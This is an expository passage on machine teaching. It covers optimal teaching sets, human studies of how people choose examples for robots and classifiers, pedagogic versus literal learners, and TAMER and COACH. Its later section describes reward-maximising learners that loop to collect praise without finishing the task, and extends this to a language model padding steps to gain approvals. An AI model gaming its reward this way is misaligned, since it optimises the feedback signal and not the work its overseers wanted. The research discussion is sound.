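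Language models can also act as the teacher. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models the route a simulated learner had taken through a network of paths with rewards. The models could reveal one path to help the learner plan a better route. Most of them chose as if they had inferred which paths the learner didn't know about. Prompts that told them to think about the learner's knowledge or the rewards changed their choices, but didn't reliably improve their later teaching.

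### What is unproved for large networks

None of this work can compute the smallest teaching set for a large language model. To solve the two-level problem exactly, a teacher would have to predict the result of a full training run for every candidate set. Zhang and colleagues connect their method to the mathematics of transformers, but their analysis focuses on a network with one layer and one attention head (the component that relates the parts of a text to one another), while large models have many layers and heads.

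Two results also suggest that the general problem is hard. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proved that the teaching dimension can grow exponentially for formulas that combine features using only "and" and "or". It also showed that the teacher's computation is NP-hard for concepts defined by two linear limits, such as one on length plus weight and another on width plus depth. A network with a few units can represent such a concept.

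These results concern teaching sets that work for every consistent learner, so they don't prove that a large network needs an enormous number of examples. Training may bias a network towards simple rules and make it much easier to teach. To use that bias, a teacher would need a precise description of it, and none exists for a large language model. A developer can instead train the model on several candidate sets and test what it has learned from each. Running the comparison on a smaller model would take less compute, but the smaller model might have a different bias and learn best from a different set.

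## How do people choose examples when they teach a machine?

The shortest way to teach the baggage limit is to show one bag just under it and one just over it, but people rarely teach this way unless told to. They usually start with the clearest case, and whether that is a good choice depends on the learner.

### Teaching a robot "graspable"

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of ordinary things, such as food, furniture and animals, along a ruler from least to most graspable, with a building fixed at one end and a toothbrush at the other. They wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. Then they taught the robot by holding up as few cards as they thought necessary and saying whether each object was graspable.

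The teachers used about eight cards on average and never more than 15. A learner that knows that only graspability matters would need just the two cards on either side of the boundary, but nobody started with those. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else that wasn't near the boundary. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

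Khan and colleagues found three strategies. Fourteen people started from the extremes and worked inwards, 14 moved along the scale from one end towards the other, and three showed only graspable objects. This classification is rough because it depends mainly on whether a person's first two cards had different labels.

The participants didn't know that the robot never learned anything and only turned its gaze towards movement in the room. The experiment therefore shows what people think a learner needs before they have seen it make a mistake. The ruler may also have influenced their choices, since the ends of a row are an obvious place to start.

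### Why it can make sense to start far from the boundary

Khan and colleagues suggest that these teachers chose their examples sensibly. A toothbrush and a building differ in graspability, but also in colour, age, price and much else, so a learner who has seen only two cards could base a rule on any of these differences.

Suppose each object has several features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and an object is graspable if its first feature is at least 0.5. The teacher shows one graspable object, whose first feature has value a, and one ungraspable object, whose first feature has value b. The learner considers only rules that set a cut-off on a single feature. It picks a rule at random from those that fit every example so far, and keeps it until an example contradicts it. The teacher wants to minimise the learner's expected error after each step but ignores the other features, so their values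 are random.

On the relevant feature, any cut-off between b and a survives. On an irrelevant feature, any cut-off between the two objects' values survives. If c is the total length of those irrelevant ranges, the expected error is

R = ((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

A rule about an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, wherever its cut-off lies. A wider gap between a and b makes the learner more likely to pick a rule about the relevant feature, but also makes the cut-off less accurate. The best compromise is

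a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2, with b = 1 − a

If c is 0, a is 0.5, so the teacher should start at the boundary. With ten features, nine are irrelevant. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so c is typically 9 × 1/3, or 3. Then a is (√15 − 3 + 1) / 2, or about 0.94, and b is about 0.06.

The advantage is small at first. After those two extreme examples, the learner still gets about 44% of new objects wrong, whereas after two examples at the boundary it would get 50% wrong, no better than chance.

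Later examples should move closer to the boundary because the first few quickly rule out most irrelevant features. An irrelevant feature remains a possible rule only if it happens to separate all the members shown so far from all the non-members. The chance of that is one in three after two members and two non-members, and one in 35 after four of each. The table shows the values the formulas give for ten features.

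| Examples so far, half of them members | Typical c | Best value of a for the latest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

The people who worked inwards narrowed the gap in a broadly similar way. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because nobody knows how many features they had in mind, and the researchers drew curves for several possible numbers. The theory also doesn't explain why another 14 people moved along the scale. It does make the testable prediction that people should start at the boundary if objects differ in only one way.

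### Habits that work between people

There is better evidence that human learners benefit from seeing clear examples first. In *Teaching by Examples*, Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (1997) ran four experiments in which 412 people learned a category and then taught it to someone else. They largely agreed on the order of examples, typically showing several ideal members, then an ideal non-member, then borderline cases. A further experiment with 60 learners compared such sequences with ones that emphasised the category's borders or dealt with one dimension at a time. People learned most efficiently from the sequences that people had naturally produced.

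People use near-misses when they can easily make them. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked online workers to write examples that would teach a friend four text patterns, such as "exactly five digits" and "enclosed in square brackets". The 39 people in the analysis wrote one to 13 strings per pattern and labelled each as a match or not; 6.6% of the labels were wrong. Many of the counter-examples were slightly edited matches, such as "1234" after "12345", or "dog" after "[dog]". Participants grouped similar strings together, and 102 of these groups began with a match, while 28 began with a counter-example.

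Khan and colleagues' formula suggests why these teachers started choosing examples near the boundary so soon. Deleting a digit from "12345" leaves almost everything else unchanged, so c is close to 0. A teacher can't do the same with photographs of ordinary objects, because no two objects differ only in graspability.

Ouyang and Frank also tested whether a program learns more if it assumes that its teacher is trying to help. Suppose a teacher gives "cats" and "dogs" as matches. The rules "ends in s" and "contains an s" both fit, so a literal learner, which checks only whether a rule fits, can't choose between them. A pedagogic learner considers which words a helpful teacher would pick for each rule. Someone teaching "contains an s" would probably include a word like "sun". Suppose they would choose two words ending in "s" only 10% of the time, while someone teaching "ends in s" would do so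 60% of the time. The pedagogic learner then gives "ends in s" a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%.

With the workers' examples, the pedagogic program did at least as well as the literal one at every setting. In one of the best cases, it gave the correct rule a probability of about 80%, compared with 25% for the literal program. But the programs had only three candidate rules for each pattern, and the pedagogic program's list of possible lessons came from lessons people had written. The task would be much harder for a program with millions of possible rules and no such list.

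### Where untrained teachers fall short

People find it harder to choose good counter-examples than good positive examples. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a robot called Simon the concept "house", a pink triangle above a square. The size of each piece and the colour of the square didn't matter. Two houses that differ in all three of these features, followed by three near-misses, are enough to eliminate every other rule.

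The participants received no advice on how to teach. Twenty-two of them started with a house, and most of their positive examples gave the robot new information. But only two people showed a house that ruled out all three irrelevant features at once. About a third of the counter-examples were as informative as they could have been. The others changed too many features or added no new information. Six people eliminated every rival rule, which took them about 11 examples on average.

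In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon, first without advice and then with one of two instructions. Ten were told to use as few examples and questions as possible, but this hardly changed the kinds of example they chose. The other ten were given the five-example strategy. Seven used the positive examples correctly, but only one person finished in five examples. A common mistake was to change the same feature twice. Suppose "ice cream" means a circle above a yellow triangle. A teacher who changes the triangle to green and then to orange shows twice that it must be yellow, but doesn't show that the shapes matter.

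Even so, the strategy made teaching faster. Among people who got Simon to classify everything correctly, those with the strategy needed about three examples and questions, while those told only to be efficient needed about seven.

The same researchers ran a larger test in which 160 online workers taught concepts such as "angry face" using drawings with eight or 16 adjustable features. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports that 17 of 80 people without guidance eliminated every rival rule, compared with 41 of 80 who had step-by-step instructions. Of the people with instructions, 57 said they had no trouble following them, but only 17 followed them perfectly. Everyone who reported difficulty mentioned the counter-examples, and some couldn't remember which features they had already changed.

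Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person show two very different members of the concept, which people find fairly easy, and that the learner then change one feature at a time and ask whether the result still belongs. This takes no more examples than the best possible teacher would need, and the learner, rather than the person, keeps track of what has been tried.

They also tested advice for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar stored one. People taught it to recognise polar bears, and half were advised to choose varied images that were easy to confuse. This group used more pictures of other animals in snow, and their classifier was more accurate than the other group's after five examples, though both groups eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy. Some people also chose a panda, which seems similar to a polar bear to a person but wasn't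 a borderline case for this classifier, because it compared only colours.

### Teaching with positive examples only

The three people who showed Khan's robot only graspable objects were all among the 16 participants who could speak freely. The other 15 could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". The three had explained why their objects were graspable, and Khan and colleagues speculate that they felt they had already described the rule. The researchers report a statistically significant difference between the groups, but three people are very few. If these three would have taught this way in either group, random assignment would have put them all in the free-speech group about one time in eight.

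Whether positive examples are enough depends on which rules the learner prefers. A classifier trained only on graspable objects can get every training example right by calling everything graspable. But an airline employee who always assumes the strictest limit that fits can learn the 55 cm limit from one accepted 55 cm bag. *Preference-based Teaching* (2017) proves results of this kind for much richer concepts. For example, a learner with suitable preferences can identify the set of all numbers that can be made by adding 6s and 10s from two positive examples, if it knows that the set is built this way from at most two numbers.

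Simon also did not need counter-examples, because it predicted by majority vote. After it sees two houses that differ in every irrelevant feature, the remaining rules require some combination of a pink top, a triangular top and a square base. There are seven such rules, not counting the one that requires nothing. If a figure's top isn't pink, four of the seven reject it, so the majority is right. The same holds for the other two features. Simon can therefore classify every figure correctly even though six of the seven rules are wrong.

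Positive examples also need to differ enough from one another. *Showing versus Doing* compares two ways to teach "even numbers", the set 2, 2, 2 and the set 2, 18, 202. Random draws from a finite list of even numbers, with repeats allowed, are equally likely to produce either set. But a learner who sees only 2s will probably conclude the concept is "the number 2".

### Teaching classifiers, programs and language models

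People seem to understand the need for variety when they teach an image classifier. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 online workers trained a neural network to tell three similar objects apart, such as three bottles, using 30 phone photographs of each object. Most varied the angle, distance, background, lighting or something similar. A few thought that nearly identical photographs were best, and some varied one object more than another. Uneven variety can create a spurious attribute. If only one of the bottles appears on grass, for example, the network may learn to identify that bottle by the grass. People also tested the network on few difficult cases, which gave them little reason to change their strategy, and most kept the same one when they had a second chance to train it.

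In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2024) found larger problems when people taught simple list operations, such as finding the largest number. Each of the 39 participants gave up to ten examples per operation, with no advice or feedback. The researchers trained five program-writing systems on each person's examples, including a small language model from 2024, and counted only the best result. An expert's examples led to a perfect program for all six operations. For checking whether a list was in ascending order, only three of the 25 participants with a computer science background gave examples that led to a perfect program, and none of the 14 without one did. The systems also learned better from random examples than from the non-experts' examples.

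Neat examples can be ambiguous. If a person gives the list 1, 2, 3 and the answer 3, the operation could be to find the largest number, the last number or the length of the list. A messier list such as 41, 7, 88, 12, with the answer 88, fits only the largest number. A stronger language model might guess the intended operation from the neat list, but it would still be a guess because the list fits all three.

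A learner can help by pointing out what its teacher has overlooked. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had 30 people teach a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards by one feature, such as colour. They expected people teaching a colour rule to keep showing the colours in it and forget to rule out shape, number and shading. One version of the agent estimated what the teacher believed it had learned. If that belief seemed wrong, the agent displayed a message naming the rule the teacher seemed to be teaching and a rival rule that was still possible. People chose more informative cards with this agent than with versions that reported only their own uncertainty. Those versions could also display two statements at once, so the extra text is less likely to explain the difference.

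The choice of examples may matter less if a language model is also given a written definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested several ways of choosing examples to add to a definition in a prompt, and none did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label.

### Matching the habit to the learner

| Habit | Learner it suits | Learner it may not suit |
|---|---|---|
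| Starting with the clearest case | One that doesn't know which feature matters | One that averages its examples, if the clearest case is extreme |
| Changing one irrelevant feature at a time | A person, who might miss something if several features changed | A program that compares all the features at once |
| Editing a member to make a near-miss | One that compares examples with one another | One that can't detect the feature that changed |
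| Showing only members | One that prefers the narrowest rule that fits | A classifier that can call everything a member |

Neural networks pose a further problem because developers usually shuffle the training data. A person who writes "12345" and then "1234" is inviting the learner to compare them, but shuffling may put thousands of other examples between them. The network still receives both labels, but not the teacher's hint that the strings belong together. Developers could preserve that hint by keeping such pairs in the same training step or by placing them next to each other in a prompt.

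## Do reward learners understand human teaching correctly?

A learner that considers why a teacher chose an example can learn faster, but it can also infer a lesson that nobody intended. If someone crosses a courtyard on the pavement, they may be showing a robot that it should keep off the grass, or they may just be walking somewhere. Praise is similarly ambiguous, because a robot could treat it as a reward to accumulate or as feedback on what it has just done.

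### Reading the teacher's intentions

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with a pair of formulas:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Here h is the concept, d is the set of examples, and ∝ means "in proportion to". In the first formula, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe in the right concept, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the sets that fit the concept. At α = 1 the teacher picks each set in proportion to the belief it would produce, and at very high values always picks the best set. In the second formula, P(h) is how likely the learner thought the concept was before seeing the examples. The learner multiplies this by the chance that a helpful teacher would have picked these examples for that concept.

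Each formula depends on the other, so one can solve them by starting with a teacher who picks examples at random, working out what a learner would conclude, letting the teacher choose with that learner in mind, and repeating until the answers settle. Shafto and colleagues call this pedagogical sampling, and they leave open whether people go through these steps mentally.

In one experiment, 18 students saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points that would help someone else guess where it was. After adjusting for the size of each area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of the points outside were close to its edge. This fits Khan and colleagues' theory, since points on a blank screen differ only in position.

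Learners also consider how a teacher chooses examples. In another experiment, 84 people saw three lines from an unfamiliar category and rated whether lines of other lengths belonged to it. The researchers told some of them that a teacher had picked the three lines and others that the lines were a random sample, whether or not this was true. People who believed that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. This is reasonable because a teacher would have included a short line and a long one to show how far the category extends.

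### A walk round the grass

*Literal or Pedagogic Human* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks whether a robot should make the same kind of inference from demonstrations. In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. Suppose it starts with a probability of one half that crossing the grass is allowed.

A literal demonstrator just wants to get across. If the grass is allowed, they pick grass or pavement equally often, and if it is forbidden, they keep to the pavement. A literal learner assumes that it is watching such a person. When it sees them on the pavement, it concludes

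P(forbidden | pavement) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3

A pedagogic demonstrator wants the robot to learn. If the grass is allowed, they have a reason to walk on it, because taking the pavement would leave the robot unsure. With α at 1, they choose each route in proportion to the probability that a literal learner who saw it would give to "allowed". That probability is 1 for the grass and 1/3 for the pavement, so they pick the pavement only a quarter of the time. A pedagogic learner takes this into account, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise this to 6/7, then 8/9, and eventually close to 1. If the demonstrator always picks the most informative route, the learner reaches certainty at once.

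The robot's certainty is justified if the person was teaching. If they were just walking to lunch, the robot has mistaken a habit for a rule. Half of the literal walkers who are allowed to cross the grass will take the pavement anyway, and a pedagogic learner will wrongly conclude from each of them that the grass is forbidden. A literal learner makes the opposite mistake with a real teacher, because it still assigns a one in three probability to the grass being allowed.

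### Showing and doing

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 59 and 58 participants after exclusions.

In the first experiment, people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Half of them only had to reach the right goal. The other half had to show a partner which goal it was, and earned a bonus if the partner did well. Suppose the right goal is to the upper right and another is to the lower right. Someone who goes right and then up at first seems to be heading for the lower goal, but going up first rules that goal out early. For two of the three goals, the direction from which people entered revealed whether they had taken the clearer route. People who were showing a partner took it on an average of 1.82 out of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for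 people who only had to reach the goal. Reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway, so the clearer route only helped a partner who was guessing along the way.

There was more to teach in the second experiment, where the grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. People doing the task took an efficient route to the goal. People demonstrating it visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also walked in loops, returning to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. The detours carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

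The researchers then gave both kinds of demonstration to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only trying to earn points. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing. Teaching can therefore help an algorithm that doesn't model the demonstrator as a teacher.

A detour across a coloured tile is good evidence that the tile is safe, even to a literal learner. Suppose a person can cross either an orange tile or a white one. The standard formula for a slightly careless demonstrator gives them a 50% chance of picking orange if it is safe and a 12% chance if it loses them two points. One crossing therefore favours "safe" by about 4 to 1, and a second raises this to about 18 to 1, so walking back and forth over orange tiles strengthens the evidence that they are safe.

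### Which misunderstanding costs more?

A robot often can't know whether a person is teaching, so Milli and Dragan compare the two ways of being wrong. They treat the situation as a game in which the person and the robot share one payoff, U. H₀ is the literal demonstrator and R₀ is the literal learner, which does as well as possible with H₀. H₁ is the pedagogic demonstrator, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would, and R₁ is the pedagogic learner, which does as well as possible with H₁. Three inequalities follow directly:

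1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ improves on H₀ when the learner is R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

Together they rank all four pairs. A literal learner with a pedagogic person ranks second, and a pedagogic learner with a literal person ranks last. The proof requires only that people's attempts to teach a literal learner don't make matters worse, not that people are good teachers.

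The courtyard can illustrate the ranking. Suppose the robot gains 3 points by crossing the grass when it is allowed and loses 1 by crossing when it is forbidden. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal learner expects to gain 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a point by crossing, so it crosses. A pedagogic learner that is certain the grass is forbidden stays off. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

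| Demonstrator | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic | 1 | 1.5 |

The theorem shows which mistake is worse, but which learner to build also depends on how many people are teaching. In this example, the literal learner always averages 1 point, and the pedagogic learner averages 0.75 + 0.75p, where p is the share of people who are teaching. The pedagogic learner does better whenever that share is more than a third, so a developer who accepts the proof could still reasonably choose the pedagogic learner.

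The evidence from real people is a stronger reason to prefer the literal learner. Milli and Dragan had both kinds of learner use the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to guess which of the eight reward functions was correct. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner when people were trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance. The theorem predicts the opposite in this case, and the pedagogic learner did do better in simulations with ideal teachers.

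One explanation is that not everyone told to teach does so in the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model fitted better than the literal one for only 70.0% of the people who were teaching, whereas the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of those just doing the task. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest didn't, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

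This explains only part of the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge, because at 90% the pedagogic learner would still have been ahead. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which the researchers haven't identified. The experiment shows that knowing someone is teaching can make a learner do worse if it is wrong about how they teach. But it had few participants and used a simple grid, so it doesn't show that a pedagogic learner will always lose.

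### Better predictions, worse guesses

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the learner by giving it a more accurate model of people, but it guessed the rewards no more accurately. In their model, each action has some chance of coming from a literal demonstrator and some chance of coming from a pedagogic one. This model predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model, and an even mixture fit best.

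They also give a small numerical example in which a better model of behaviour makes the guesses worse. In it, a robot watches nine people who each take one of three routes to a café or a library.

| Destination | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 2 people | 1 person | 0 |
| Library | 0 | 2 people | 4 people |

The first model of these people matches the table exactly. In it, café visitors take the left route two thirds of the time and the middle route one third, and library visitors take the middle route one third of the time and the right route two thirds. The second model is the same for café visitors but swaps the library figures, so most library visitors take the middle route. These nine journeys are a quarter as probable under the second model as under the first.

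Now the robot has to infer people's destinations from their routes, and it starts by assuming that the two destinations are equally likely. For everyone who took the left or right route, both models give the true destination a probability of 1. For the middle route, the first model gives each destination a probability of one half, while the second gives the library two thirds. Two of the three people who took the middle route were going to the library. The first model therefore gives the nine true destinations a combined probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, and the second gives them ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔, or about 14.8%.

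The second model does better here because its mistake about routes happens to cancel the robot's mistaken assumption that the destinations were equally likely. Six of the nine people were going to the library, and if the robot had started from that proportion, the first model would also have given the library a probability of two thirds. The example shows that a developer can't judge a model of human behaviour by its predictions alone, but it doesn't justify using inaccurate models in general.

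More generally, to infer a goal, the learner needs to know how behaviour differs between goals. A model can owe much of its predictive accuracy to habits that people have whatever their goal, such as pausing at corners, and still get those differences wrong. Developers can test for this directly by collecting demonstrations from people with known goals and measuring how often the learner identifies the goal.

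### The case for cooperative learners

Researchers who want robots to expect teaching can point to the top of Milli and Dragan's ranking, where the person teaches and the robot expects it. This is the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. As Milli and Dragan describe it, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The shared reward gives the person a reason to act informatively and the robot a reason to learn from the person's actions.

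Ordinary learning from demonstrations is a special case with two phases, in which the person first demonstrates and the robot then acts. In the second phase, the robot does best by working out how probable each reward function is and choosing the behaviour with the highest average reward, as it did when it weighed 3 points against 1 in the courtyard. In the first phase, the person may do better by giving up some reward to make the demonstration clearer, as a teacher does by taking a longer route across the grass.

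This is a sound account of what an ideal pair would do, but it requires the teacher and learner to reason in compatible ways. The experiment with coloured tiles suggests that people and a standard model of teaching may not. Milli and Dragan propose building robots that people find easy to teach. A simple literal learner might be easier to teach because a person can more easily predict what it will conclude.

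Later work found large gains when the teacher and learner were both machines. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) used two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks, with 35 goals such as putting two blocks side by side or building a pyramid. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the goal is to have the blue block next to the green one. If the teacher moves the blue block over, it ends up near both of the others and the goal is unclear, whereas moving the green block to the blue one leaves only one interpretation.

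The pedagogic teacher learned to do this by earning an extra reward whenever it correctly inferred its own goal from what it had just done. The "pragmatic" learner earned the same kind of reward for its own actions. The table gives the results with 100 demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher and learner | Goals the learner identified | Goals the learner could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 50% |
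| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 50% | 63% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 85% |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 89% |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gaps were much smaller, and even the weakest pair could reach 93% of the goals.

These results don't contradict Milli and Dragan's, because a pragmatic learner in this experiment doesn't assume that its teacher is being informative. It learns to act in ways that make its own goals easy to recognise. Since it interprets a demonstration by inferring which goal would have led it to act that way, it also becomes better at recognising other agents' goals, which is why it improved even with an ordinary teacher. The teacher also had the same body and goals and a similar training procedure, so the learner's model of its teacher was far more accurate than a robot's model of a person is likely to be.

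Ouyang and Frank tested a pedagogic program that did no worse than the literal one, and it is a better reply. Its expectations about teaching came from real lessons, whereas the learner in the coloured-tile experiment relied on a theory of how people should teach. This suggests collecting examples of how people teach a particular kind of task before building a learner that interprets their teaching.

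Human learners can also expect too much of a teacher. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching helps children learn the intended lesson quickly but limits the other possibilities they consider. A child may assume that the lesson would have included anything worth knowing. A pedagogic robot makes the same assumption when it concludes that the grass is forbidden because nobody walked on it.

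### Praise that a learner can collect for ever

Teachers often say whether an action was good instead of demonstrating it. The simplest design treats their feedback as a reward and has the learner maximise the total. Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk along a path into the house, and gives it a biscuit for every step towards the door, including the last one through it. The dog is two steps from the door. If it counts each reward at 0.9 of its value for every step it has to wait, going inside is worth

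1 + 0.9 = 1.9

If the owner ignores steps in the wrong direction, the dog can instead step forward for a biscuit, step back, and step forward again. Doing this for ever is worth

1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3

So a dog that maximises biscuits never goes inside. If the owner scolds it for each step back, and each scolding cancels half a biscuit, the loop is still worth about 2.9 biscuits. Each scolding has to cancel at least 0.71 of a biscuit before going inside is worth more. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

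Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used these loops to test whether people treat rewards as incentives or as messages. If people think of rewards as incentives, they should avoid creating loops, or at least remove them when a learner starts to exploit them. If they think of rewards as messages, a loop does no harm, because a dog that understands "yes, that was right" has no reason to go back for another biscuit.

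The researchers asked 39 online participants to train virtual dogs to follow a path along two sides of a small garden without stepping into it. Participants saw every possible step and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. Afterwards they judged which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. One loop, which led up the path, through the garden and back to the start, earned the dog more than a full portion of treats on average.

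The feedback fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was going the wrong way. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the direction. The remaining eight followed less common patterns.

People might still withdraw the praise once a learner has mastered the task. The researchers tested this with a dog that improved over several days and then performed perfectly for seven days. Praise for the steps along the path fell gradually but was well above zero at the end. By then the loop through the garden no longer reliably gave the dog a net positive reward, although other loops still could have.

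The strongest evidence comes from three final experiments, in which 540 people trained learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably went on to finish the task. The reward maximisers walked back and forth collecting praise. People didn't reduce their praise when this happened, and in two of the three experiments they gave some of these learners slightly more. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child on the way to the bathroom.

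A simulated teacher that rewarded only the final step and punished steps backwards or into the garden could train every kind of learner, so the task itself was not the problem. A better optimiser would not have helped either. Learners that planned ahead were generally harder to train than those that relied on trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops.

People also seem to interpret feedback as communication when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same message. A teacher who relies on this with other people may not realise that a reward learner only adds up the rewards it receives.

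### TAMER and COACH

Two well-known methods let a robot learn from praise without maximising the total. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed the first, TAMER, in the late 2000s. It trains a model H to predict how a person would rate an action a in a situation s, and then picks

the action a with the highest H(s, a)

TAMER chooses the action it predicts will get the best immediate rating, and ignores later ratings. Two steps from the door, it predicts a biscuit for going forward and nothing for going back, so it goes forward, and then does so again. It doesn't follow the loop, because the loop's extra biscuits all come later. But this works only if the right action gets the best rating. The 16 people who rewarded every step onto the path might praise a step back as much as a step forward, and TAMER would then not prefer either.

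TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same rating however well the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain tiles. One group first saw the dog go straight across the forbidden tiles twice, a second saw it take a safe but slow route twice, and a third saw it take the best route twice. In all three groups, the dog then took the slow route, and the researchers recorded the feedback people gave its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

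| What the dog did before | Average response to the slow route |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden tiles | +9.8 |
| Took the slow route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the slow route when it was an improvement on bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. A learner that treats ratings as fixed would average the positive and negative responses and might conclude that taking that route hardly matters.

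MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, to learn from feedback of this kind. It treats each response as an estimate of the advantage of an action, which is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then carries on as usual. V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose the bad, slow and best routes are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The slow route then has an advantage of +5 for a dog that always takes the bad route and −5 for a dog that always takes the best one. COACH makes an action more likely after a positive response and less likely after a negative one, so both responses push the dog in the right direction.

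The two methods also differ when the teacher stops giving feedback, as a person may stop praising a dog that has learned its lesson. COACH leaves its behaviour unchanged, whereas a TAMER learner that records silence as a rating of zero may lower its estimate of the correct action and start to unlearn it. COACH also has to allow for human reaction times. People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and the robot in the researchers' trials made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback arrived 6 to 24 decisions late. COACH therefore applies each response to earlier actions, giving less weight to older ones. The researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviours.

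But human feedback doesn't match COACH's assumption exactly either. If a dog always takes the slow route, that route has an advantage of zero, because it is neither better nor worse than usual. People gave it feedback of −18.3, perhaps because they were punishing the lack of progress. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, praise for a dog that already performed perfectly should have dropped to zero under COACH's assumption, but it only declined. Teachers seem to respond partly to how good an action is and partly to how much better it is than they expected.

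The choice of method therefore depends on what the teacher's feedback means. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested TAMER and a version of COACH on a simulated grid, with three kinds of computer-generated feedback. The version of COACH learned from all three. TAMER did poorly when the feedback was an ordinary reward for the latest step, as expected, because it looks only one step ahead and needs feedback that already accounts for long-term consequences. TAMER also struggled with feedback based on advantage, although it had done well in some earlier experiments.

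*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published nearly a decade after COACH, states that this field's central theoretical contribution is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. It classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward with predicted human approval, and COACH as one that guides the learner's behaviour without redefining its goal. It adds that the insight applies beyond human feedback.

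The same problem could arise when a language model works through a long task and a person approves each sensible step. If the developer adds up the approvals, the model can score more by taking more steps, just as the dog collects more biscuits by walking back and forth. Giving credit only for steps that improve the chance of success would remove that incentive, but the experiments with dogs suggest that people won't reliably give feedback that way. A single judgement of the finished work avoids the problem, but gives the model less information about which steps were good.

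## How should the two answers in a preference pair differ?

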